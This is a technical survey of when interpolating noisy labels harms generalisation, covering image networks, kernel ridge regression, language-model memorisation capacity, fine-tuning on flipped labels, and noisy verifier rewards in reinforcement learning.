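Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that fitting further did harm on a large data set without added noise. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 90. The test loss rose while the training loss kept falling, and the best model came from the middle of the run. On CIFAR-10, the smaller ResNet18 fitted all its training data without this deterioration. Wen and colleagues call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop as the model fits more of its data. This definition is closer to harmless interpolation than to a vanishing excess risk.

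They attribute the difference to wrong or ambiguous labels in ImageNet combined with mild overparameterisation. Their networks have roughly ten million parameters. That is about eight for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but more than a hundred for each image in CIFAR-10. They support the explanation with a theorem about linear classifiers for two Gaussian clusters, in which the number of parameters is a fixed multiple r of the number of examples and a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong. Without label noise, the interpolating classifier's error falls to zero as the data grow. With it, the error on correctly labelled inputs stays above the smaller of 0.023 and

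(ρ/(c·r)) · exp(−c·r/ρ)

for some constant c. With early stopping, the error again falls to zero.

This bound proves that some error remains, but not that the error is noticeable. With c = 1, eight parameters per example and 10 per cent wrong labels, the bound is below 10^(−36), so the theorem cannot explain the size of the deterioration on ImageNet. The test loss can also rise without more wrong answers, because the network assigns higher probabilities to the wrong answers it gives.

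Their controlled experiments are better evidence. After they flipped between 10 and 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet18's validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply during training, with larger falls at higher noise levels. With 20 per cent noise, widening a 16-layer network up to fourfold improved its final accuracy but barely changed its best accuracy during training, so the extra parameters reduced the harm from interpolation. But in Aerni and colleagues' circles-and-crosses experiment, a large gap remained even after much greater widening, so the benefit of width seems to depend on the network's inductive bias.

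### From harmless to harmful with more data

Some learners interpolate harmlessly in one study and seem to have a lasting error in another. Both findings can hold if the main source of error changes as the data grow. With few examples, most of the error comes from signal the learner has not yet captured, and a ridge penalty would only increase that error. More examples reduce it, but the error a tempered interpolator makes by fitting noise stays the same. Eventually noise becomes the main source of error, and regularisation begins to help.

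The kernel formula makes it possible to follow one learner through this change. A ridge penalty lowers the inflation factor A but increases the missing signal M. Take the Laplace exponent for ten dimensions, a = 1.1, with a noise variance of 1 and signal variances that fall as i^(−2). The interpolator's missing signal then falls in proportion to 1/n. If it equals 1,000/n, choosing the best ridge penalty at each sample size gives these values:

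| Examples | Missing signal | Interpolator's excess risk | Best ridge's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

No positive penalty helps while the missing signal is above (a − 1)σ²/(2 − a), or 0.11 here. The interpolator therefore becomes harmful at about 9,000 examples. Beyond that, its error keeps falling but only towards 0.10, while the regularised version's error continues towards zero. With a noise variance of 4, the change would come at about 2,250 examples.

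Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, found a closely related transition in kernel ridge regression. As the sample grows, the error first falls at the rate typical of noiseless data, then at the rate typical of noisy data. They also observed this transition on real data sets. Their result supports the mechanism, but it describes how fast the error falls and does not directly compare interpolation with the best penalty.

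The network experiments fit this account, though none of them was designed to test it. On SVHN, the error of early-stopped networks kept falling as the training set grew, while the error of interpolating networks levelled off. Wen and colleagues made interpolation harmful on CIFAR-10 by adding label noise, which, like a larger training set, increases the effect of noise relative to statistical bias. The filter-size threshold of Aerni and colleagues is also the point where the effect of noise exceeds that of statistical bias. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is weaker evidence, because the two data sets differ in difficulty, label quality and parameters per image as well as in size.

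More data does not always cause the change. In the convolutional kernel theorem, the dimension grows with the sample, and a wide-filter interpolator can stay harmless at every sample size. The account applies when the source of data stays fixed and the learner can eventually find the signal. Under those conditions, early stopping that showed no benefit on a small pilot sample may still help on the full data set, so it is worth testing again there.

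## Whether large language models fit their data perfectly, and how strong their bias is

Interpolation, or fitting every training example, is most likely to be harmless when a model has only a weak inductive bias. Developers train a large language model in several stages, and the perfect fit and the weak bias have to occur in the same stage. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it on much smaller sets of example answers and human judgements. Pretraining does not come close to a perfect fit. Some later stages can reach one, but by then the model may have acquired a strong bias.

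### Measuring memorisation in bits

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. This is also the number of bits needed to record that token with the model's help. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a token with probability 1 takes none. A perfect fit would mean zero loss on every token of the training text.

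Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this link to measure memorisation capacity, the most information a model can store about its training data. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits and contains no pattern to learn. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, its weights must hold the other 604. For N training sequences,

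memorised bits = 704·N + Σ log₂ p(sequence)

The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the total number of bits memorised levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Across models of different widths and depths, capacity ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, which they summarise as about 3.6. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average by only 9 per cent. These estimates are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

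Other experiments give much lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports 0.785 bits per parameter from a study of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts new examples well. These networks also learned random data, but they had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and had to predict one label per example, not every token in a sequence. Training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Both forms of regularisation work against memorisation. Training also stopped once the loss had not improved for 100 passes through the data. Song and Ye describe their figure as storage achieved under these conditions, "not an architecture-wide capacity upper bound", so it does not contradict the higher estimate.

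How much a model stores also depends on how often its training data is repeated. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) cite Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when they trained on random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others.

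Basareh and colleagues also question whether capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. When they tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes, the number of random facts a one-layer transformer could memorise grew exponentially with its width. That result leaves out the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary item, which grew with the number of facts. Still, the number of bits stored per parameter evidently depends on the task and the training effort, so 3.6 is a convenient benchmark rather than a constant of the architecture.

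### Why pretraining does not interpolate

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the company DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

1.6 trillion × 3.6 ≈ 5.8 trillion bits

which is 0.17 bits for each training token. The same calculation for the models in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives even less room.

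| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Capacity in bits | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 0.17 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion (main stage) | 0.12 trillion | 0.02 |

To fit its data perfectly, a model only has to store what it can't predict from general patterns such as grammar. For 0.17 bits per token to be enough, those patterns alone would have to give the correct next token a probability of about 89 per cent on average (a geometric average, since losses add). Ordinary text is much less predictable than that, and the patterns themselves also take up capacity.

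The calculation extrapolates from measurements on models with at most 20 million parameters to models thousands of times larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Morris and colleagues did not test that design. A cruder limit avoids both problems, because weights cannot hold more information than the bits used to store them. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up 25.6 trillion bits, or 0.78 per training token. This limit holds however fast capacity grows with width, and the true limit is lower, since DeepSeek stores many of the parameters in only 4 bits.

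Token counts include repeated text, so there are fewer distinct tokens to store. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 capped repetition at four to seven passes, depending on the source. Even if every part of the corpus had appeared seven times, the 32-billion-parameter model would have had only about 0.15 bits of storage capacity per distinct token.

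Most details also seem to fade soon after the model trains on them. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repetition. Its loss was lower on text it had recently trained on than on new text, but most of this advantage disappeared within 1 to 5 billion further tokens. The advantage might last longer in a larger model.

Large language models don't fit their whole training corpus perfectly, but they can learn passages that recur often in it exactly. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that commercial models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book word for word.

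### Many valid continuations

A good language model should have a positive training loss. After "The weather today is", both "sunny" and "cloudy" are reasonable. If these words appear 100 times in the corpus with no text before them, followed 60 times by "sunny" and 40 times by "cloudy", the best prediction is 60 per cent for "sunny" and 40 per cent for "cloudy". The average loss on the next word is then 0.97 bits, and a larger model cannot reduce it because the contexts are identical.

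Longer contexts are usually unique, so a model with enough capacity could store the continuation of each one. It would then treat one writer's choice of word as the only correct answer. Nobody could predict that choice from the context, so it affects the fit in the same way as label noise, even though it isn't a mistake.

The formulas that developers use to predict the effect of scale include this unavoidable loss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the standard form

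loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. The loss approaches L₀, not zero, as the model and the data grow.

Some of the remaining loss comes from signal the model has not learned. Huang and colleagues added new tasks to the pretraining text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In the smaller models, learning from common tasks kept overwriting what the models had learned about rare ones. Regularisation is unlikely to remove this error, because it comes from failing to learn signal rather than from fitting noise.

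### Later stages that can reach a near-perfect fit

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model to reproduce example answers. These data sets are small enough for the model to memorise. Suppose one contains 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 5,760 bits for every token.

Many developers train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters can store at least about 2 bits per adapter parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 40 million parameters could store 16 bits per token of the example data set, more than the 11 bits in each of Morris and colleagues' random tokens.

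How closely the model fits then depends mainly on how long training lasts. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models reproduced nearly every response token after 16 passes over either 200 or 3,200 examples. But *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends about two passes, because the loss on held-out data rises after that. Fine-tuning can therefore interpolate the data, but a developer who follows this advice will often stop before it does. The loss never reaches zero, because finite scores cannot produce a probability of 1, so a practical criterion for interpolation is that the model ranks the training answer first in every case, even when that answer is wrong.

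A reward model can memorise its data even more easily. It scores possible responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Its own training data are pairs of responses with a label for the one an annotator preferred. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. Each label is a choice between two options and carries at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits. The developers of Cohere's model Command A report in *Command A* (2025) that reward models memorise heavily and that their performance collapses on a second pass through the same data. They therefore limited the first training stage, with about 4 million examples, to one pass. The capacity for a near-perfect fit is clearly there, but good practice may avoid using it.

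In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses during training and receives scores for them, so there is no fixed list of answers to fit perfectly. Noise in the reward model's training labels can still affect the language model through the scores.

### Little built-in structure, or a strong learned preference

A standard transformer has few restrictions like those of a convolutional network, where a 5 × 5 filter covers only one small patch of an image. Each token in a transformer can draw on any earlier token. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes earlier research that treats this as a lack of inductive bias. Attention, the mechanism that determines which tokens influence one another, has no particular structure when it begins with ordinary random weights. When researchers gave it a spatial structure at the start, performance improved on small and medium-sized data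 sets and remained competitive on large ones. This fits the view that transformers start with little structure and acquire it from data.

Still, the architecture favours some functions over others. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) summarises evidence that transformers are biased towards simple functions, and finds that this bias in neural networks depends on design choices such as the activation function. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) shows that some built-in tendencies survive pretraining. Pretrained models still struggled to extend certain copying and retrieval tasks to longer inputs when the relevant item was not unique, although fine-tuning could teach them this.

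The case for a strong bias is better after pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use a trained model's weights, which don't count towards its length, and might contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a large language model to perform strongly.

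Program length is a rough measure of a model's preference for good solutions. A program of b bits selects one of at most 2^b alternatives, so a short program can find a good solution only if the model already makes that solution easy to reach. The measured lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. They also show that part of the preference comes from post-training. With models that had only been pretrained, programs often had to be megabytes or gigabytes long to reach the best scores, and post-training shortened them by several orders of magnitude.

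*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) offers more direct evidence that pretraining can create an inductive bias. Small transformers were pretrained on data generated by simple rules and then fine-tuned on other tasks. Adding random noise to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning steadily reduced the benefit of pretraining. On some tasks, shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, also reduced it. The bias therefore depended on precise structure in the weights, not just on their scale.

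These two views are compatible because they describe the model at different stages. A transformer with random weights may have a weak bias, but pretraining does not fit a large corpus perfectly. Once pretrained, the model can fit a fine-tuning set perfectly, but it may then have a strong bias toward certain solutions. If both descriptions are right, the model does not combine a perfect fit with a weak bias at either stage.

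That would not make interpolation harmful in every fine-tuning run. The linear model with ten strong and 100,000 weak directions also has a clear bias, yet it can fit label noise with little harm to its predictions on new data, whereas fitting noise with the narrow convolutional filter does more damage. A pretrained model might behave in either way, because it has billions of weights in which to isolate wrong answers but might instead fit them by changing features that it uses for everything else.

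The literature has no agreed scale for the strength of a model's inductive bias. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers have no precise way to compare the biases of architectures except by testing them empirically. Researchers can still measure directly whether fitting noisy data does harm, without first measuring how strong the bias is.

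### A test with known label noise

The test adapts Aerni and colleagues' experiments to fine-tuning:

1. Choose a task with answers that can be checked, and set aside clean validation and test sets.
2. Replace a known fraction of the training answers, such as 10 per cent, with random wrong ones, and keep a record of the changes.
3. Fine-tune until the model reproduces all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and save it at regular intervals.
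4. Use the validation set to find the best stopping point, and compare that version with the interpolating one on the test set.
5. Repeat the procedure without added noise.

The last step is necessary because long fine-tuning can do damage for other reasons, such as making the model forget what it learned earlier. If E is the test error, the harm from fitting the added noise is

harm = (E_interpolating − E_stopped) with noise − (E_interpolating − E_stopped) without noise

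Suppose that with 10 per cent wrong answers in the training data, the interpolating model errs on 12 per cent of test questions and the early-stopped one on 7 per cent. Without added noise, the figures are 6.5 and 6 per cent. The gap between the models is 5 percentage points with the noise and 0.5 without it, so the harm from fitting the noise is 4.5 points, or 0.45 points for each point of noise. For comparison, the interpolating image networks of Mallinar and colleagues lost about one point of accuracy per point of noise.

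Comparing only the noisy and clean runs of a fully trained model would give a difference of 5.5 points, which includes the effect of having fewer correct answers to learn from. Experiments that report accuracy at increasing noise levels, such as the reward-model study in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), can't separate out this effect unless they also vary the stopping point.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, ran a test close to this one. They trained small transformers on 40,000 additions, 5 per cent of them with wrong sums. After the models had memorised the errors, their accuracy on new additions was still nearly perfect. But these models started from random weights, so the result is not evidence about a preference acquired in pretraining. Running the test on the same architecture with and without pretraining would isolate its effect. The task would have to be one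 that both versions can learn, such as addition, because memorising errors can't much reduce the accuracy of a model that never learned the task.

The early-stopped version needs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule, since a model saved halfway through a longer run may do worse simply because its learning rate is still high. An adapter that can only just store the data would be near the interpolation threshold, so the test should include larger adapters. It should also cover several data-set sizes, because the harm may appear only with more data. With 1,000 test questions and an error rate near 10 per cent, each measured error rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is too large to detect a small gap.

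Accuracy alone can miss some of the harm. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that random label flips barely changed reward models' accuracy up to a point but did change their confidence, so the comparison should also include test loss. A small gap would not prove that the bias is weak, since a strong bias may not suit the task.

Real label errors are also less evenly spread than errors made by random replacement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) therefore treats injected noise as a stand-in for real errors and also tests noise that swaps easily confused labels. Adding such noise to the fine-tuning test, with the same number of wrong answers, would show whether a result for random errors also holds when they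 cluster in difficult cases.

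## What happens when language models memorise wrong answers

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 combine a perfect fit, random errors and an earlier-stopped version of the model for comparison, which are the main parts of the test in the previous section. In the closest match, small transformers learned arithmetic, and memorising a few wrong sums did almost no damage. The evidence from large pretrained models is more mixed.

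### Four hundred examples, 128 times

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues fitted language models to their training data far more closely than most developers do. They fine-tuned pretrained models on long worked solutions that other models had written. Every run in the main comparison used 51,200 weight updates, but the runs ranged from one pass over 51,200 examples to 128 passes over 400. They tested the models on competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

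Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. The table shows average accuracy on the three tests, in per cent.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
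| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

After 32 or more passes through the training data, all three models ranked the correct next token first throughout the examples the researchers checked, so they interpolated in the practical sense. Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out solutions rose as its accuracy improved. This can happen because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to another writer's exact words. A model that has become very confident in its own way of solving problems assigns those words a low probability, even if it reaches the right answer.

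Much of the improvement came from finishing. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens per question, and a solution that ran out of space counted as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24 per cent of its solutions after a single pass and about 89 per cent after 32 passes. The GPQA results separate finishing from answering correctly:

| Passes | Finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
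|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Overall accuracy tripled, while accuracy among finished attempts hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that repetition taught the model to finish long solutions. Its reasoning may also have improved without this showing in the last column, because the few solutions that the single-pass model finished may have been for easier questions.

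The researchers compared training on solutions with correct and wrong final answers, all written by Qwen3-8B. This was the closest they came to testing label noise, which they did not add. After 16 passes over 400 examples, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3 per cent on GPQA if it had trained on solutions with wrong answers and 23.4 per cent if it had trained on correct ones. On the two AIME sets, it scored 40.0 and 33.3 per cent after training on wrong answers, compared with 37.3 and 34.2 per cent after training on correct ones.

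Qwen3-8B probably made these errors on harder problems, which Kopiczko and colleagues suggest may be why the solutions were still useful. A long solution can also contain many valid steps before it goes wrong, and the wrong answer takes up only a few tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model memorises randomly replaced answers.

Accuracy can fall as training examples are repeated more often. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy peaked at 29.1 per cent after 8 passes, when it reproduced 96 per cent of the training tokens, and fell to 12.4 per cent after 128. Qwen3-8B declined less, and Olmo3-7B stayed level. The 8-pass run also had 16 times as many different examples as the 128-pass run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping early. Fitting the data too closely and seeing too little variety could each explain the fall.

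### Correct sums inside models that memorised wrong ones

Du and colleagues come closest to combining all three, because they also compared their small transformers, trained on addition, with checkpoints from before the models memorised the random wrong sums.

The researchers mostly examined the leading digit of the answer. By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen their correct sums. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after about step 5,000, and even then it computed the correct answer internally. When the researchers read off a prediction one layer before the end, it was the correct digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised one about 10 per cent. At the final layer, it was the correct digit close to 0 per cent of the time and the memorised one close to 100 per cent.

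Before memorisation, for example, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data contained the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, whose correct answer is 7564. After memorisation, the neuron's response to this addition had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern of responses had changed little. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics. Replacing the upper layers' neuron responses with those from the earlier checkpoint removed much of the memorisation and returned accuracy on new additions to 100 per cent, so the memorised errors had done very little harm.

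A second task suggests that memorised errors also depend on the reasoning that produces correct answers. The models learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require working out who the mentor is. Removing the mentor's identity from a model's internal state made the model worse at reproducing memorised wrong answers too, although a lookup table from questions to answers would not need that information. Transformers can apparently fit an error by adjusting features they also use for other examples, with the effect limited to that one example, much as a straight line can have a spike at one noisy point and stay straight elsewhere.

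The tasks were simple, though, and Du and colleagues tried noise levels of only 2, 5 and 10 per cent. They expect performance on new examples to collapse at higher levels.

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied much heavier noise in modular addition, where sums wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Liu and Lu trained networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced up to about 80 per cent of the training answers with random wrong ones. Most of their experiments used two-layer networks, not transformers. With enough neurons, these networks fitted every training answer. At 80 per cent noise they answered new sums badly, even though their weights contained the rule for adding correctly.

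The rule takes the form of waves. In a simplified network that squares its neurons' inputs, a neuron contributes to the score of answer c for the sum a + b through

[cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)]² · cos(wc + φ₃)

where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. Multiplying this out produces, among other terms, a multiple of

cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, this term is largest exactly when c is the correct wrapped sum. That is true for every neuron, while the other terms differ from neuron to neuron and tend to cancel.

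The trained networks used a different activation function but had nearly the same structure. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and deleted the rest. The filtered networks answered new sums almost perfectly, even when 80 per cent of the training labels had been wrong. The deleted parts mostly held the memorised noise.

They also tried the method on one transformer, at a noise level they do not state. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer cut the share of wrong training labels it reproduced from 100 to 36.8 per cent, and raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent. Some of this gain may not come from undoing the damage caused by wrong labels, because similar filtering also improved two-layer networks trained on clean data.

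Interpolation can still do harm when a network contains the correct rule, because users see only the network's output. The filter also works only for someone who already knows what the rule looks like. When Liu and Lu selected useful neurons without that knowledge, accuracy improved much less.

They compared different strengths of weight decay but did not test early stopping, which might not have helped. Their networks fitted the training data long before they could answer new sums, so stopping at the point of perfect fit would have produced a poor model. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the model learned the rule before it memorised the errors, so stopping in between would have kept the rule without the errors.

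Liu and Lu also report that their networks fitted wrong labels sooner than correct ones at the very start of training, and that the same happened on the MNIST digits. The MNIST figures don't support this. After one pass, the network matched 10.87 per cent of the wrong labels and 2.86 per cent of the correct ones. But a network that misses the correct digit 97 per cent of the time will match a wrong label picked at random from the other nine digits about 10.8 per cent of the time, without having memorised anything.

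### Flipped labels in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes over the training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models for three passes on 10,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, after flipping some of the labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
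|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The researchers apparently chose at least some of the flipped labels for their influence on the model. GPT-2's score of 75.5 per cent matches a run in which they flipped the most influential labels. When they flipped 40 per cent of labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3 per cent.

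The results also depended on the random seed. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 run with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, changing only the seed, and got scores of 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 per cent. Guessing would score about 50. Because scores can vary this much, the single runs in the table cannot show that larger models tolerate noise better.

The damage also varied between tasks. In question answering, where the researchers swapped in answers to other questions, Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 79.0 when 20 per cent of the answers were wrong and to 52.2 at 30 per cent, but was 73.9 at 40 per cent. In translation, ten passes over data in which 40 per cent of the target sentences were unrelated lowered its score only from 52.0 to 50.4.

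These results don't measure the harm from interpolation, because the study does not report how many of the wrong labels each model had fitted and includes no early-stopped comparison. The Llama-2 run that scored 95.7 per cent may have memorised the flipped labels harmlessly, or it may have learned only from the 60 per cent of labels that were correct.

### Flipped labels in a prompt

Wrong labels can also appear in a prompt. In in-context learning, a prompt contains several solved examples, and the model works out the task from them without any change to its weights. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested what happens when some of those examples have the wrong label. They used a strongly simplified stand-in for a transformer, with a single matrix W of trained weights. It sees N points xᵢ with labels yᵢ of 1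 or −1, and classifies a new point x by the sign of

(1/N) Σ yᵢ · xᵢᵀWx

Like the minimum-norm interpolator, it predicts from inner products between new and known points. Each point is its true label times a hidden direction, plus Gaussian noise.

A rough calculation with W set to the identity matrix shows how this model can fit wrong labels and still classify new points correctly. Suppose there are 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, with a hidden direction of length 6.45 and 20 per cent of the labels flipped. Each example's inner product with itself is about 1,042, so its own label contributes about 1,042/20 = 52 to its score. The other examples push a mislabelled point's score towards its true label by only about 24, so the model reproduces the wrong label. No example contributes such a large term to a new point's score. Together, the examples push that score towards the true label by about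 25, with random variation of about 8, so the model usually classifies the point correctly. In this setting, Chandrupatla and colleagues report perfect accuracy on the prompt's examples and on new points.

They also report that the model fits the prompt and classifies new points well when 40 per cent of the labels are flipped. If "well" means near-perfect accuracy, this cannot be right for prompts with 20 labels, each flipped independently with that probability. In about 13 per cent of such prompts, more than half of the labels are wrong, so the examples fit the opposite rule better. In another 12 per cent, exactly half are wrong and the model can only guess. The best possible accuracy on new points is therefore about 81 per cent. A higher score would suggest that the test prompts contained fewer flips than intended.

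The labels were flipped at random. Early stopping has no direct equivalent for examples that the model only reads in a prompt. The result also depended on a strong signal. Accuracy was no better than chance when the hidden direction had length 1.35 in 1,500 dimensions and the labels of the new points were noisy too. The study also tested commercial language models on this kind of task but describes no flipped labels in those tests, so we don't know whether they behave the same way.

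### Random errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and an automatic checker marks each response as right or wrong. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The model has no fixed list of answers to memorise, so these experiments test tolerance to noise rather than interpolation.

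A short calculation shows why some tolerance is possible. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong response with probability p and rejects a correct one with probability q. The expected reward is then p for a wrong response and 1 − q for a correct one, a difference of

J = 1 − p − q

J is 1 when there are no errors and 0.2 when 40 per cent of all marks are flipped. When J is positive, correct responses still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues (2026) use J to study the noise level at which learning breaks down. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Their coding experiments matched these predictions, although accepting wrong programs did more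 damage than rejecting correct ones at the same J.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 programming problems and drew new random errors each time a problem came up. When they reversed the marks of whole groups of programs, Qwen3 8B's score on 90 other problems stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to 20 per cent noise. It fell by about 2 points at 30 per cent and by much more at 40 per cent and above. Some of these differences were smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20 per cent noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

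Reversing the marks of individual programs did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. The training algorithm subtracts the group average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all four programs in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, even if the checker reverses the whole group. But if the checker wrongly rejects one of them, that program gets a value of −1.73 and the model learns to avoid a correct solution. Groups with four correct programs become more common as the model improves.

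Plesner and colleagues report scores for the best and final checkpoints of each run, which allows a rough comparison between stopping early and training to the end. Each score is an average reward from an error-free checker.

| Model and training rewards | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no errors | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3 8B, 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.008 |
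| Qwen3 8B, 10% of programs reversed | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no errors | 0.658 | 0.505 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of groups reversed | 0.651 | 0.542 | 0.109 |

In these runs, the noise did not increase the drop in score from the best checkpoint to the final one, so there is no sign that training longer on random errors did extra harm. Llama's score fell late in training even when the data had no errors. The comparison is weak because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 90 problems and some settings had only one run. In a single run with GLM4 9B, reversing individual programs did increase the drop, from 0.021 to 0.031.

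Studies disagree about how much random noise a model can withstand. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 per cent of questions flipped, compared with 75.85 per cent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a fixed number of passes, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and left out the usual limit on the size of each policy change. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup may explain part of the disagreement.

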